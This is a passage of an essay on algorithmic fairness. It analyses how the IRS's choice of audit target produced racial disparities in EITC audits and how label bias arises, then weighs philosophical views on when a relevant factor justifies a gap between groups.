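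Black claimants tended to underreport larger amounts, but other claimants accounted for a disproportionate share of the very largest amounts. The IRS audits fewer than 1.5% of claimants, so the largest cases would matter far more than the average if it wanted to find the most unpaid tax.

### Credits or all unpaid tax

The IRS's main program for auditing EITC claimants predicts wrongly claimed refundable credits, a narrower target than unpaid tax. The government pays out these credits even to people who owe no tax. A plumber who hides $80,000 of income may wrongly receive the EITC, but most of the government's loss is the tax on the hidden income, which this target largely excludes.

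Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing the same number of EITC claimants to audit. The table shows the resulting audit rates, based on their lower estimate of the racial gap.

| How the IRS chooses | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
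| Largest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target from credit errors to all unpaid tax reverses the disparity. A search for credit errors mostly finds people who claimed a child they weren't entitled to claim. About 27% of Black claimants made such an error, compared with 16% of others. The rules may contribute to this difference, because they can prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child they help support, and Black Americans have lower marriage rates. A search for all unpaid tax mostly finds unreported business income, and the people who hid the most were disproportionately not Black.

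An earlier version of the study, published in January 2023, also attributed part of the disparity to trying to minimize audits that find no error instead of looking for the largest sums. The later version weakens that claim, finding that within credit audits it made little difference whether a model targeted any overclaim or the largest ones. The disparity depended more on whether the model targeted credits or everything a taxpayer owed.

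The target doesn't explain the whole gap. If the IRS had known exactly who overclaimed the most credits, Black claimants' audit rate would have been 1.1 percentage points higher than other claimants', but the actual gap was nearly 2 points. Poor data on families may account for part of the rest. The birth records of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lacked information about the father, which made it harder for the IRS to confirm valid claims.

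Past audit records may be biased too. The IRS conducts most EITC audits by mail, and it usually disallows the credit if the taxpayer doesn't reply. Suppose it audits 100 people in each of two groups, and 30 in each group claimed the credit wrongly. If 10% of the honest claimants in Group 1 and 30% in Group 2 never reply, the IRS will record 37 wrong claims in Group 1 and 51 in Group 2. IRS officials told the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. As Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias* explains, the IRS plans new audits partly from past results, so it could end up selecting people who don't answer letters instead of people who break the rules.

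The IRS had a practical reason to concentrate on credits. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370 in staff time, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that looking for all unpaid tax would raise the cost of these audits roughly tenfold, but that the additional tax found would far exceed the expense. If the IRS's budget is fixed, however, it might have to give up ten credit audits for each business audit. By the study's averages, those ten audits would find about $50,000 in wrongly claimed credits, while the business audit would find about $10,000 in unpaid tax. Choosing only the biggest business cases would narrow the difference.

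### What the IRS did next

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's early findings indicated that it might be auditing Black taxpayers at higher rates. He said the agency was considering a broader target than EITC overclaims. In a second letter that September, the IRS (2023) said its own work had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised to cut mail audits of refundable credits substantially and had already changed how its risk score used information about where children live.

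The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, reviewed these efforts in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The IRS had introduced a new scoring model, sharply reduced EITC audits and planned two trials of machine learning. One trial, which began in August 2024, looks for improper business expenses on returns that claim the EITC or other refundable credits, and so tests the study's main suggestion. But the IRS had not set a measurable goal for reducing the racial gap, and TIGTA warned that without one, the agency couldn't tell whether its changes had worked.

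Fewer EITC audits should reduce the overall gap in audit rates between Black taxpayers and others, but they don't necessarily change the relative gap among EITC claimants. If the IRS halved every claimant's chance of an audit, Black claimants would still face about three times the risk that other claimants face.

The IRS is under growing pressure to return to the old target. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the rate of improper payments on refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, a total of about $28.1 billion. *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (CBS News) reports that the agency has also lost thousands of auditors and other staff, and that its audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025. A short-staffed agency has more reason to prefer cheap audits. Middle-income taxpayers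 remain the least likely to be audited, according to *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026).

### Why more covariates don't help

A developer who learns that a score is biased may want to give the model more information. This helps if the model lacks a good predictor of the right outcome, but it doesn't correct a bad label. Let Y be the outcome that matters and B the error in recording it, so that the label is Y + B. With covariates W, even a perfect model of the label predicts

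E[Y + B | W = w] = E[Y | W = w] + E[B | W = w]

where E means the average. More covariates improve the estimate of the error along with the estimate of need, and the model adds the two together.

Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions. One lives near the hospital, and her care costs $8,000 a year. The other lives an hour away and sees doctors less often, so her care costs $6,000. A model that uses only the number of conditions predicts $7,000 for both. If the developer adds distance, the model correctly predicts $8,000 and $6,000. It now predicts cost more accurately but ranks need less accurately, because it gives the distant patient the same rank as a patient near the hospital who has only three conditions.

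*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) gives a formula for a similar problem with applications. Suppose past reviewers overrated every man by b points and underrated every woman by b points. Someone then rewrites an application so that it seems to come from a man instead of a woman. The reviewers' bias raises the score from a perfect model of their ratings by

2b × (increase in the probability that the applicant is a man, judging by the application).

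If b is 5 and the rewriting raises that probability from 30% to 80%, the applicant gains 5 points. Removing names reduces the bias only if the rest of the application doesn't reveal the applicant's sex, so extra details can make the problem worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines how the choice of risk factors affects which patients a program selects in the hospital case.

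### Checking the label

The most useful check is to compare groups on a second, more direct outcome at equal scores. If H is that outcome and S is the score, the analyst tests whether

E[H | S = s, A = a] = E[H | S = s, A = b].

At the hospital, H was the number of chronic conditions, and the comparison revealed a gap that did not show up in costs. The analyst needs to know H for everyone or for a random sample. The IRS gets such a sample from its random audits, but most lenders have nothing similar.

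The second outcome should also have different sources of error from the first. Blood pressure is a good check on medical bills as a measure of health, because the reading doesn't depend on what the patient spent. Heavier policing of a neighborhood produces more arrests and more convictions, so convictions are a poor check on arrests as a measure of crime.

Another check is to rerun the rule with a different defensible target. If the groups' selection rates barely change, the choice of target probably isn't responsible for the gap. If they change as much as they did in the tax simulations, the organization should have to explain why it chose one target over the other. Ranking a random sample by its true outcomes, as Elzayn and colleagues did, helps separate the effect of the target from that of poor predictions.

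Ordinary fairness tests don't replace these checks. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that a model can pass such tests while predicting the wrong quantity. The paper proposes testing whether a finished model predicts its intended target better than it predicts something it isn't supposed to track.

### Bad measurement or a bad standard

A defender of risk-based decisions can reply that these cases show only that organizations should measure risk properly. This is largely right in the hospital case. Statistical parity would have reduced the Black share of automatic selections from 18% to 12%, making the problem worse. The remedy was to keep a single cutoff and apply it to a better estimate of need.

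But the reply means that anyone who uses risk to justify a gap has to show that the score measures the right thing. The hospital score was calibrated for cost and treated people with equal predicted costs alike, so it passed the tests that a defender of risk-based decisions would normally apply. It took evidence from outside the model to show that the score was measuring the wrong thing.

The reply works less well for tax audits. The IRS says it wants to select people solely by their risk of noncompliance, and by that standard its target was too narrow, because wrongly claimed credits are only one kind of noncompliance. But a supporter of credit audits could say that stopping improper payments deserves priority, or that cheap audits let the agency check more people. More accurate data would not settle whether a dollar of wrongly claimed credit matters more than a dollar of tax on hidden income.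 Federal law doesn't require the IRS to put credits first, so the agency has to justify that priority, taking into account the hardship of freezing a poor family's refund during an audit.

In both cases, raw disparities gave researchers a reason to investigate. Before the tax study, one analyst had noticed that the ten most heavily audited counties were mostly Black, and TIGTA had found unusually many EITC audits in five southern states. Those figures were compatible with a harmless explanation, which researchers then had reason to test.

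At the hospital, the raw gap in illness was the useful warning, because the gap in selection rates suggested that the wrong group was disadvantaged. Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions, over 50% more than the white patients' average of 1.2. Yet Black patients' average score was at the 52nd percentile, only slightly above the 50th for white patients.

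## Which causes of a group difference count as a justification

Better records couldn't settle what the IRS should prioritize, and they can't settle whether an unjust history undermines the justification for a gap that a relevant factor explains. This second question arises in the last version of the certificate example, where the employer tests accurately for a skill the job needs and hires 30 of 100 applicants from Group 1 but 15 of 100 from Group 2, whom the schools long excluded.

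### Relevance is enough

One answer is that the difference in skill justifies the gap, however that difference arose. The employer held everyone to the same standard, and the job requires it. An employer can find out what a job requires, but it can hardly trace how each applicant came to have or lack a skill.

Hedden (2021) supports part of this answer with a thought experiment in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Each person is randomly assigned a coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and a room, A or B. An algorithm uses the labeled chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. No other method could predict better, and the algorithm does not use the room.

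In Hedden's numbers, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads on the labels | 12 people at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 people at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People who get heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predictions of heads | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) |
| Wrong predictions among people who get tails | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Wrong predictions among people who get heads | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

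Of the eleven proposed tests of fairness that Hedden considers, the algorithm passes only calibration. It fails the rest, including statistical parity and equal error rates. The flawless selector failed statistical parity because the groups had different base rates, but here the base rates are equal, since half the people in each room get heads. The algorithm fails because of infra-marginality, in that most coins in Room A strongly favor heads or tails, while every coin in Room B is close to 50%.

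A single fair algorithm that fails a test shows that fairness doesn't require passing it, though Hedden accepts that failure may still be some evidence of unfairness. But his coin example doesn't show that a relevant factor always justifies a gap between groups, since nobody in it got a worse coin because of their room. In another version, people acquired their characteristics unjustly, but Hedden still assigns the rooms at random, so being in a particular room doesn't explain anyone's characteristics.

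The example is harder to judge if a steward gives Room B the worse coins out of spite. The algorithm still reads every label correctly and is still calibrated, but Hedden's definitions leave open whether it is fair to pay people according to their scores. He holds that someone suffers unfairness because of a trait only if the trait causes or explains the treatment, and he notes that it could do so through other traits. Here, a person's room explains which coin they got, which in turn explains their score.

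A defender of relevance can reply that the steward committed the wrong, and that misreading the labels would only add a mistake. This reply is convincing for the predictions but less so for the payments, which the organizers could divide differently.

Hedden treats the fairness of a prediction and the fairness of a decision as separate questions. He compares an algorithm to a charge for driving into a city at rush hour, which takes a larger share of a poor driver's income. He would keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners, because a single policy need not fix both traffic and inequality. Similarly, a government could keep an accurate algorithm and pay reparations, or an agency could use different cutoffs for different groups (which US law forbids for employment tests). If no such remedy is feasible, he thinks there is sometimes good reason to change or abandon a fair algorithm because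 of its effects. So anyone who says that relevance makes the decision fair, as well as the prediction, needs an argument that Hedden doesn't give.

### Why equal results are not the default

The economist Thomas Sowell attacks the expectation of equal results more directly. In *Discrimination and Disparities* (2018), he argues that success usually requires several things at once, so modest differences in each can produce a large difference in outcomes. If a career has five independent requirements, and 80% of Group 1 and 70% of Group 2 meet each one, then

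Group 1: 0.8⁵ = 33%

Group 2: 0.7⁵ = 17%

meet all five. The ratio is 0.88 for each requirement and only 0.51 for the career.

Sowell adds that results are unequal even among children of the same parents. Firstborns are overrepresented among finalists for National Merit scholarships, an American academic award. So he sees no reason to expect equal results from groups that differ in average age, location and history.

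This is a good argument against treating proportional results as what would happen if everyone behaved fairly. But the same multiplication can magnify a wrong. Suppose 80% of both groups meet four of the requirements, but a discriminatory school reduces the share of Group 2 who meet the fifth from 80% to 40%. The ratio for the career is then 0.5, almost the same as before. Sowell would answer that the school is to blame, since the institution whose figures reveal a gap need not have caused it. That is true, but it still doesn't settle what the employer should do about a gap that someone else caused.

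### Two worldviews

Other philosophers and computer scientists think the answer depends on why the groups differ. Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian gave this idea an influential form in 2016. They separated the qualities that a decision-maker wants to know about, such as the ability to sell, from the available records, such as a résumé. Since nobody can observe the qualities directly, an analyst must assume something about how the records relate to them. They described two such assumptions, which they called worldviews:

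- "What you see is what you get": the records reflect the qualities accurately.
- "We're all equal": the groups have the same qualities on average, so any difference in their records is an error.

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, worked out which fairness test suits each worldview. With Q = 1 for a person who truly has the quality, a decision rule amplifies a disparity if

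|P(D = 1 | A = a) − P(D = 1 | A = b)| > |P(Q = 1 | A = a) − P(Q = 1 | A = b)|

or in words, if the gap in decisions is larger than the real gap between the groups. If the groups are equal, the right side is zero and only statistical parity avoids amplification. If the records are accurate, equal error rates are enough. The gap in selection rates is then (p₁ − p₂)(t − f), as in the mortgage example from Bargh and colleagues, and t − f can't be more than 1 or less than −1.

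Choosing the wrong worldview is harmful. If an analyst requires statistical parity when the groups really differ by g, the decisions can be correct for at most 1 − g/2 of people, averaged across the two groups. For the service that 30% of one group and 15% of the other need, the limit is 92.5%, or at least 15 errors among 200 people. If the analyst instead relies on biased records, a rule can have equal error rates according to those records and still amplify the real disparity.

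Yeom and Tschantz consider both worldviews unrealistic and propose a range between them, in which some fraction of the recorded gap is real. If the records show a gap of 15 points and two-thirds of it is real, the decisions may differ by up to 10 points. This is a sensible way to describe partial bias, but estimating the fraction requires evidence from outside the records. Researchers at the hospital could compare medical bills with illnesses, whereas most employers have no second measure like that.

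The employer's skill test is accurate, so on this approach the 15-point gap does not amplify any disparity. As an exception, Yeom and Tschantz think it may be fair to correct a historical wrong by amplifying a disparity that benefits an oppressed group.

### When the difference has an unjust origin

"We're all equal" can mean that groups have equal abilities now or that they had equal potential at birth. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) separates these two claims. If the employer's two groups had equal potential, the schools produced the difference in skill that an accurate test later measured.

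In an example from the philosopher Reuben Binns, women's records show that they repay loans less often than men. The records may be wrong because lenders overlook men's late payments. Or they may be accurate, because women are more often single parents and find it harder to repay. The women control neither the lenders' leniency nor the social arrangements that leave more of them raising children alone. If it is unfair for someone to lose out because of a faulty record, it seems equally unfair for them to lose out because of an unjust disadvantage.

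This reasoning suggests that decision-makers should use statistical parity if and only if the groups had equal potential at birth and either mismeasurement or injustice has since made them look different. But people disagree about which later differences are unjust. Luck egalitarians object to any inequality for which people aren't responsible. John Rawls accepted inequalities that reflect talent and motivation, as long as class of birth doesn't shape them and the arrangement does as much as possible for the worst-off. If parents in one culture read more bedtime stories, their children may do better at school. A luck egalitarian would consider that unfair to the other children, but many people wouldn't.

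The same disagreement applies to the gap between men's and women's admission rates at Berkeley. Applicants chose their own departments, so the gap seems to be their responsibility. But if men and women began with the same potential, something must have led them to choose differently on average, and no individual applicant was responsible for that cause. Whether this makes the gap unjust depends on the cause and on which theory of justice is right.

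Hertweck and colleagues reject the rule they have built, using a counterexample for each half of it.

The first case concerns a severe disorder that begins before birth. Pollution makes it more common in one group, whose members live near factories because discrimination has kept them poor. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes monthly migraines for the child, and a perfect test shows which pregnancies need it. The poorer group therefore receives more treatment. The groups had equal potential and an injustice caused the difference, so the rule requires statistical parity. But parity would mean leaving a child with the disorder or giving a healthy child migraines. At least one person would then have a complaint, although nobody has one about the accurate decisions.

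The second example involves drones that rescue people from a flood. One group lives mostly in a crowded city and the other mostly in the suburbs, only because people in each group mildly prefer to live near each other. A flight to the city is more likely to save someone, so a program that maximizes rescues makes city residents ten times as likely to survive. No injustice produced the difference, but Hertweck and colleagues think fairness is still a reason to give both groups equal chances of rescue. They think the program should balance this against the number of lives saved.

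Giving everyone an equal chance of being saved can mean saving fewer people. Suppose 100 people are stranded in the city and 100 in the suburbs, and 60 flights are available. Each flight has a 90% chance of saving one person in the city or a 45% chance in the suburbs. Sending every flight to the city saves 54 people on average. Equal chances require 20 flights to the city and 40 to the suburbs, which saves an average of 18 people in each place, or 36 in all.

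The flood is the weaker counterexample, as its inventors concede. A suburban resident's complaint is that someone else's life counted for more because of where that person lived. The complaint would be just as strong if both areas had the same mix of groups, so it supports equal chances for individuals, and for groups only incidentally.

The disorder example is much more convincing, and it has the same structure as diabetes screening. A defender of the rule could limit it to things that everyone wants, such as jobs and loans. Hertweck and colleagues answer that few benefits are so simple, since a student can suffer from admission to a university that is too demanding. They conclude that whether parity is fair depends on both the cause of a difference and how the decisions affect people's well-being.

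### Carrying an injustice forward

An unjust cause might still count against a decision without requiring equal rates. Hellman, a law professor, argues that people have a moral reason not to compound injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains this as a reason not to carry a wrong forward, or into a new area of life, when dealing with its victims. Here, the employer denies members of Group 2 jobs because they lack the education that the schools denied them. Other reasons, such as the danger of hiring an untrained electrician, can outweigh the reason not to compound injustice.

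Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, reach a similar view by starting from the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. They imagine a lender whose software predicts default accurately and refuses four applicants with similar risk scores:

- A is a single mother who has gaps in her employment because she couldn't find affordable childcare.
- B and C are a couple from a district where lenders once refused to do business because of the residents' race. It still has poor schools and a polluting highway.
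- D is just as likely to default but has suffered no comparable disadvantage.

The lender has treated like cases alike, if likeness is judged by risk. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that the lender has ignored a morally important difference between D and the others. They also point out that the software's accuracy depends on the injustice continuing. Districts where lenders once refused loans tend to be hotter today because they have more pavement and fewer trees, so average temperature might help predict default. If conditions in those districts improved, temperature would no longer help predict default.

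They say the lender should find out how injustice affected each case and consider other options, such as a different interest rate or conditions, but not that it must approve A, B and C. They call acting on the score without such thought "doxastic negligence," meaning forming a belief too carelessly. This advice is reasonable, but it leaves out the hardest step. A loan officer who has learned everything about A still has to decide how much extra risk her history justifies accepting, and D can fairly ask why someone with the same risk got a better offer.

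The usual reply is that the lender didn't cause the disadvantage and is the wrong party to repair it. These two claims are not equally strong.

Hellman describes a duty not to make a wrong worse, rather than a duty to repair it. A lender can violate that duty without having started the wrong, so saying it didn't cause the disadvantage is a weak answer to her. That answer is also sometimes false. Duke Power had segregated its own workforce, and lenders as an industry helped create the conditions in B and C's district. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that this history raises the moral stakes for lenders today, and that private companies have duties of justice because they shape people's opportunities so much.

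A duty not to compound injustice needs limits. A grocer who won't give free bread to a customer whose wallet was stolen is also acting on the effects of a wrong, but few people would blame the grocer. Hellman can say that the cost of the bread outweighs the reason to provide it. But if ordinary business costs are always enough, the duty matters only when avoiding the harm costs little. The duty would still give an employer a moral reason to choose the test with the smaller gap between groups when two tests predict performance equally well, much as the last step of the legal test for disparate impact does.

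The argument about who should pay is stronger. Say a lender earns $6,000 on a mortgage that a borrower repays and loses $60,000 on one that defaults. For an applicant with a 12% risk of default, the expected result is

0.88 × $6,000 − 0.12 × $60,000 = −$1,920.

If a public fund covered a third of any loss, the lender would expect to gain $480 instead, and the public would pay $2,400 on average. Taxpayers as a whole are arguably a fairer source of money than whichever lender A happens to visit. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach agree that changing laws or institutions may often be better than changing an algorithm. But no such fund may exist, and then A's only hope is the lender. (Nor does the fund protect A, who still has a 12% chance of defaulting and perhaps losing her home.)

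### Covariates that are part of the group

Everything so far assumes that one can separate a person's race or sex from the factors that explain a gap. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann challenged this in 2020. In their example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, software that has no data on anyone's sex learns to predict that mathematics graduates will be good programmers. An analyst who compares men and women with the same degree may find no gap. But society steers men toward mathematics and women away from it. If being a likely mathematics student is part of what it is to be a man in that society, the software is using sex when it relies on the degree.

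Hu and Kohler-Hausmann claim that the mathematics degree helps make up the social category. A mediator, as one might call department choice at Berkeley, is instead a separate thing that sex influences, so an analyst can at least imagine changing one and leaving the other alone. As a rough analogy, what a $20 bill can buy is most of what makes it a $20 bill, so comparing it with a $5 bill while holding equal what each can buy would show no difference. Similarly, comparing Black and white applicants with equal income, wealth and neighborhoods may remove much of what it means to be Black in the United States.

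The philosopher Naftali Weinberger replied in 2022 that researchers can study the signals of race or sex instead. An experimenter can change the name on a résumé, leave everything else the same and see whether employers respond differently. This doesn't require imagining a person whose race has changed. It is a good defense of tests for disparate treatment, but it doesn't show that the other items on the résumé are fair grounds for a decision, which is what a disparate impact claim disputes.

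The strong version of the criticism, that any comparison based on a label for race or sex is meaningless, is also too broad. Accepting it would mean discarding the evidence that California officers search Black people more often than white people at the same estimated risk, as well as the evidence that clears Berkeley's committees. It is easier to accept the more modest claim that an analyst who adjusts for a degree or an income has taken a position on what race or sex is, and should defend it. But even if mathematics is part of the social meaning of sex, that doesn't settle whether an employer may require it, since programmers may need it anyway.

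Adjusting for race and sex separately can also misdescribe people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach borrow an example from the philosopher Katharine Jenkins. If women have paid jobs less often than men, and Black people less often than white people, an analyst who adds the two differences would predict that Black women have paid jobs least often. But Black women might have paid jobs more often than either white women or Black men, because they need the money and employers readily hire them as domestic workers. An analyst who saw only their high employment rate could miss the injustice behind it.

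### Equal outcomes as a goal

The historian Ibram X. Kendi rejects the search for a justification. In *How to Be an Antiracist* (2019), he calls a policy racist if it produces or sustains inequity between racial groups, whatever its makers intended. He argues that no racial group is inferior to another, so lasting gaps between them must come from policies.

The best reason to take this view seriously is that relevant standards can keep a gap going indefinitely. For example, an employer might reject people because they lack a skill. They lack it because they went to poor schools, and they went to those schools because their parents couldn't get a mortgage in a better district. The lender refused the parents because they earned too little, which was because an earlier employer had rejected them for lacking the same skill. Everyone in the circle may be applying an accurate and relevant standard,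 so asking each of them for a justification will never close the gap.

Sowell's evidence is a serious objection to Kendi's premise. Groups can be equal in natural ability and still differ in age, location or the work they prefer. If one group is ten years younger on average, it will probably earn less even under fair policies. Kendi's defenders can reply that such factors are unlikely to explain gaps as large and persistent as the one in wealth between Black and white Americans. That may well be right, but showing it still requires examining what causes the gap.

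The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson supports reducing gaps without calling each one a wrong. He argues that banks and others should care when inequality follows racial lines because of the harm this pattern does. Unlike Hellman's argument, his doesn't depend on how the pattern arose. In a passage that Hedden quotes, he says bans on disparate impact are best seen as "redistributive programs to expand access to opportunity." On this view, an employer who must change a test hasn't necessarily treated anyone unfairly, but the law may still require it to contribute to a public goal.

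### The levelling-down objection

Another objection applies to parity even as a goal. In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen imagines a hospital that tests tumors for cancer. A malignant tumor is fatal without treatment, but the treatment has severe side effects. Half of the tumors in the majority group are malignant, compared with 20% in the minority.

If each group has 100 patients, a perfect test selects 50 majority patients and 20 minority patients for treatment. The hospital could equalize the rates by leaving 30 majority patients to die, or by giving 30 minority patients a harsh treatment they don't need. Either change makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. Philosophers call this "levelling down," after an objection Derek Parfit raised against egalitarianism. Thomsen thinks there is no moral reason for parity at all, rather than a reason that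 these harms outweigh, and so a failure of parity can't be what makes a decision bad.

He uses the same reasoning against requiring equal accuracy. If a test is right for 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients, and nobody can improve the lower figure, making the test worse for the majority helps no one.

Some egalitarians accept that levelling down is better in one respect because it increases equality. Thomsen answers that these egalitarians care about how well people's whole lives go, and that equal rates of diagnosis are a poor guide to this. Statistical parity also treats all gaps alike, so it supports taking a benefit from a disadvantaged group whenever that group receives it more often.

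This is a decisive objection to equal rates as a general requirement, but it is weaker against Kendi, who could say that the hospital should aim for equal health rather than equal diagnoses. Equal health would require treating more majority patients. The objection applies again only if someone proposes to equalize health or wealth by making the better-off group worse off. Someone who rejects that proposal presumably objects to how badly the worse-off group is doing rather than to the gap itself.

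As with scarce diabetes tests, the objection has little force when places are limited, because a change toward parity then benefits somebody. Thomsen holds that unequal effects are bad when and because they cause harm. He discusses a university with 100 places as a problem for this view, since the number of disappointed applicants is the same whoever is admitted. He answers that the same rejection can do more harm to a person or group that is already vulnerable, such as an applicant with few other opportunities. This would justify some preference for disadvantaged applicants, but how much depends on facts about their lives, not on a ratio of admission rates.

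### A gap as a presumption

A milder proposal is to presume that a large gap is unfair until the decision-maker, who usually holds the evidence, explains it. US employment law works roughly this way, shifting the burden of proof to the employer once a claimant has shown that a particular practice causes the gap.

Several philosophers also treat other statistical differences as evidence of unfairness that further facts could rebut. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King, for example, argued in 2025 that fairness requires a decision-maker to care equally about each group, and suggested comparing each group's ratio of false positives to false negatives. A court may care less about the freedom of Black people if it wrongly jails many Black defendants for each one it wrongly releases, but wrongly releases many white defendants for each one it wrongly jails.

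A presumption is useful when nobody knows why a gap exists. It doesn't help with the employer's skill test, where everyone knows that Group 2 scores lower because the schools excluded its members. The employer will give that explanation, and someone must still decide whether it justifies the gap.

### Base rate tracking

Between requiring equal scores and permitting any difference, there is a standard that the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed in 2022. Under base rate tracking, the difference between two groups' average risk scores should equal the difference between their base rates:

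E[S | A = a] − E[S | A = b] = P(Y = 1 | A = a) − P(Y = 1 | A = b).

If 30% of one group and 15% of another will default, the groups' average scores should be 15 points apart. A larger gap would overstate the difference between the groups, and a smaller one would understate it. Calibrated scores meet this standard because each group's average score equals its base rate. The algorithm in the coin example also meets it, since the average score is 50% in both rooms.

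Eva appeals to the common intuition that if one group really poses more risk than another, giving both the same rating is unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that fairness sometimes means ignoring such differences. Airports screen everyone's bags, although some passengers pose more risk, and many people would think it unfair to single out a group. Eva could reply that the example concerns what officials do with an estimate of risk, since they can have accurate estimates and still decide to screen everyone.

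A more serious problem is that averages give little information about individuals. In a group of 100 people of whom 30 will default, a lender could give those 30 a risk score of zero and the other 70 a score of about 43%. The average is 30%, as the standard requires, but the people who will default have lower risk scores than the people who will repay.

Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes judging a standard by what it would require if it held for every possible way of dividing people into groups, including groups of one. Calibration would then require perfect predictions. Equal error rates would require only that everyone who will default gets one score and everyone who won't gets another, even if the people who won't default get the higher risk score. Eva's standard does well on this test because if one person will default and another won't, their scores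 must differ by 100 points, so the first must get 100% and the second zero. A version that compares ratios would also allow scores of 50% and zero, which Stewart sees as a point in favor of using differences.

Real algorithms can't come close to being calibrated for every group. Hu argued in 2025 that this undermines the usual case for calibration, which is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. A score of 10% may be right on average for both men and women, yet too high for rural men and too low for urban men. Whether the score means the same thing for everyone therefore depends on which groups the analyst compares.

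Base rate tracking is a compromise on how large a gap in scores should be, whatever caused it. If segregated schools or past exclusion from credit produced the 15-point difference, Eva's standard still requires the scores to reflect it. That is reasonable for a prediction, but it doesn't settle what a lender or employer should do next.

### Where the positions part

The employer's choice looks different if the employer can teach the missing skill. Suppose it could train 15 more applicants from Group 2 and has jobs for them. The table compares what each position implies when training is impossible and when it is cheap.

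| Position | Training is impossible | Training is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance is enough | The gap is justified | The gap is still justified, and training is optional |
| Parity for unjust differences (the rule that Hertweck and colleagues reject) | The employer should equalize hiring rates anyway | The employer should train people and equalize the rates |
| Avoid compounding injustice | The employer may hire on skill if the job truly needs it | The employer should train people |
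| Equal outcomes as a goal | The gap is still wrong, and policy on schools or hiring must change | The employer should train people, perhaps with public money |

When training is impossible, only the rejected rule clearly requires the employer to hire people who can't do the job. Hellman and a defender of relevance would both let the employer hire the 45 people with the skill. Kendi would still condemn the policies that sustain the gap, but he could direct the remedy at the schools.

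When training is cheap, the defender of relevance disagrees with all the others about whether the employer owes anything to people whom the schools wronged. Those who think it does give different reasons. Hellman's is that the schools acted unjustly, while for Eidelson it would be enough that the gap adds to a harmful pattern. They could also disagree about how much the employer must spend before the cost becomes someone else's responsibility.
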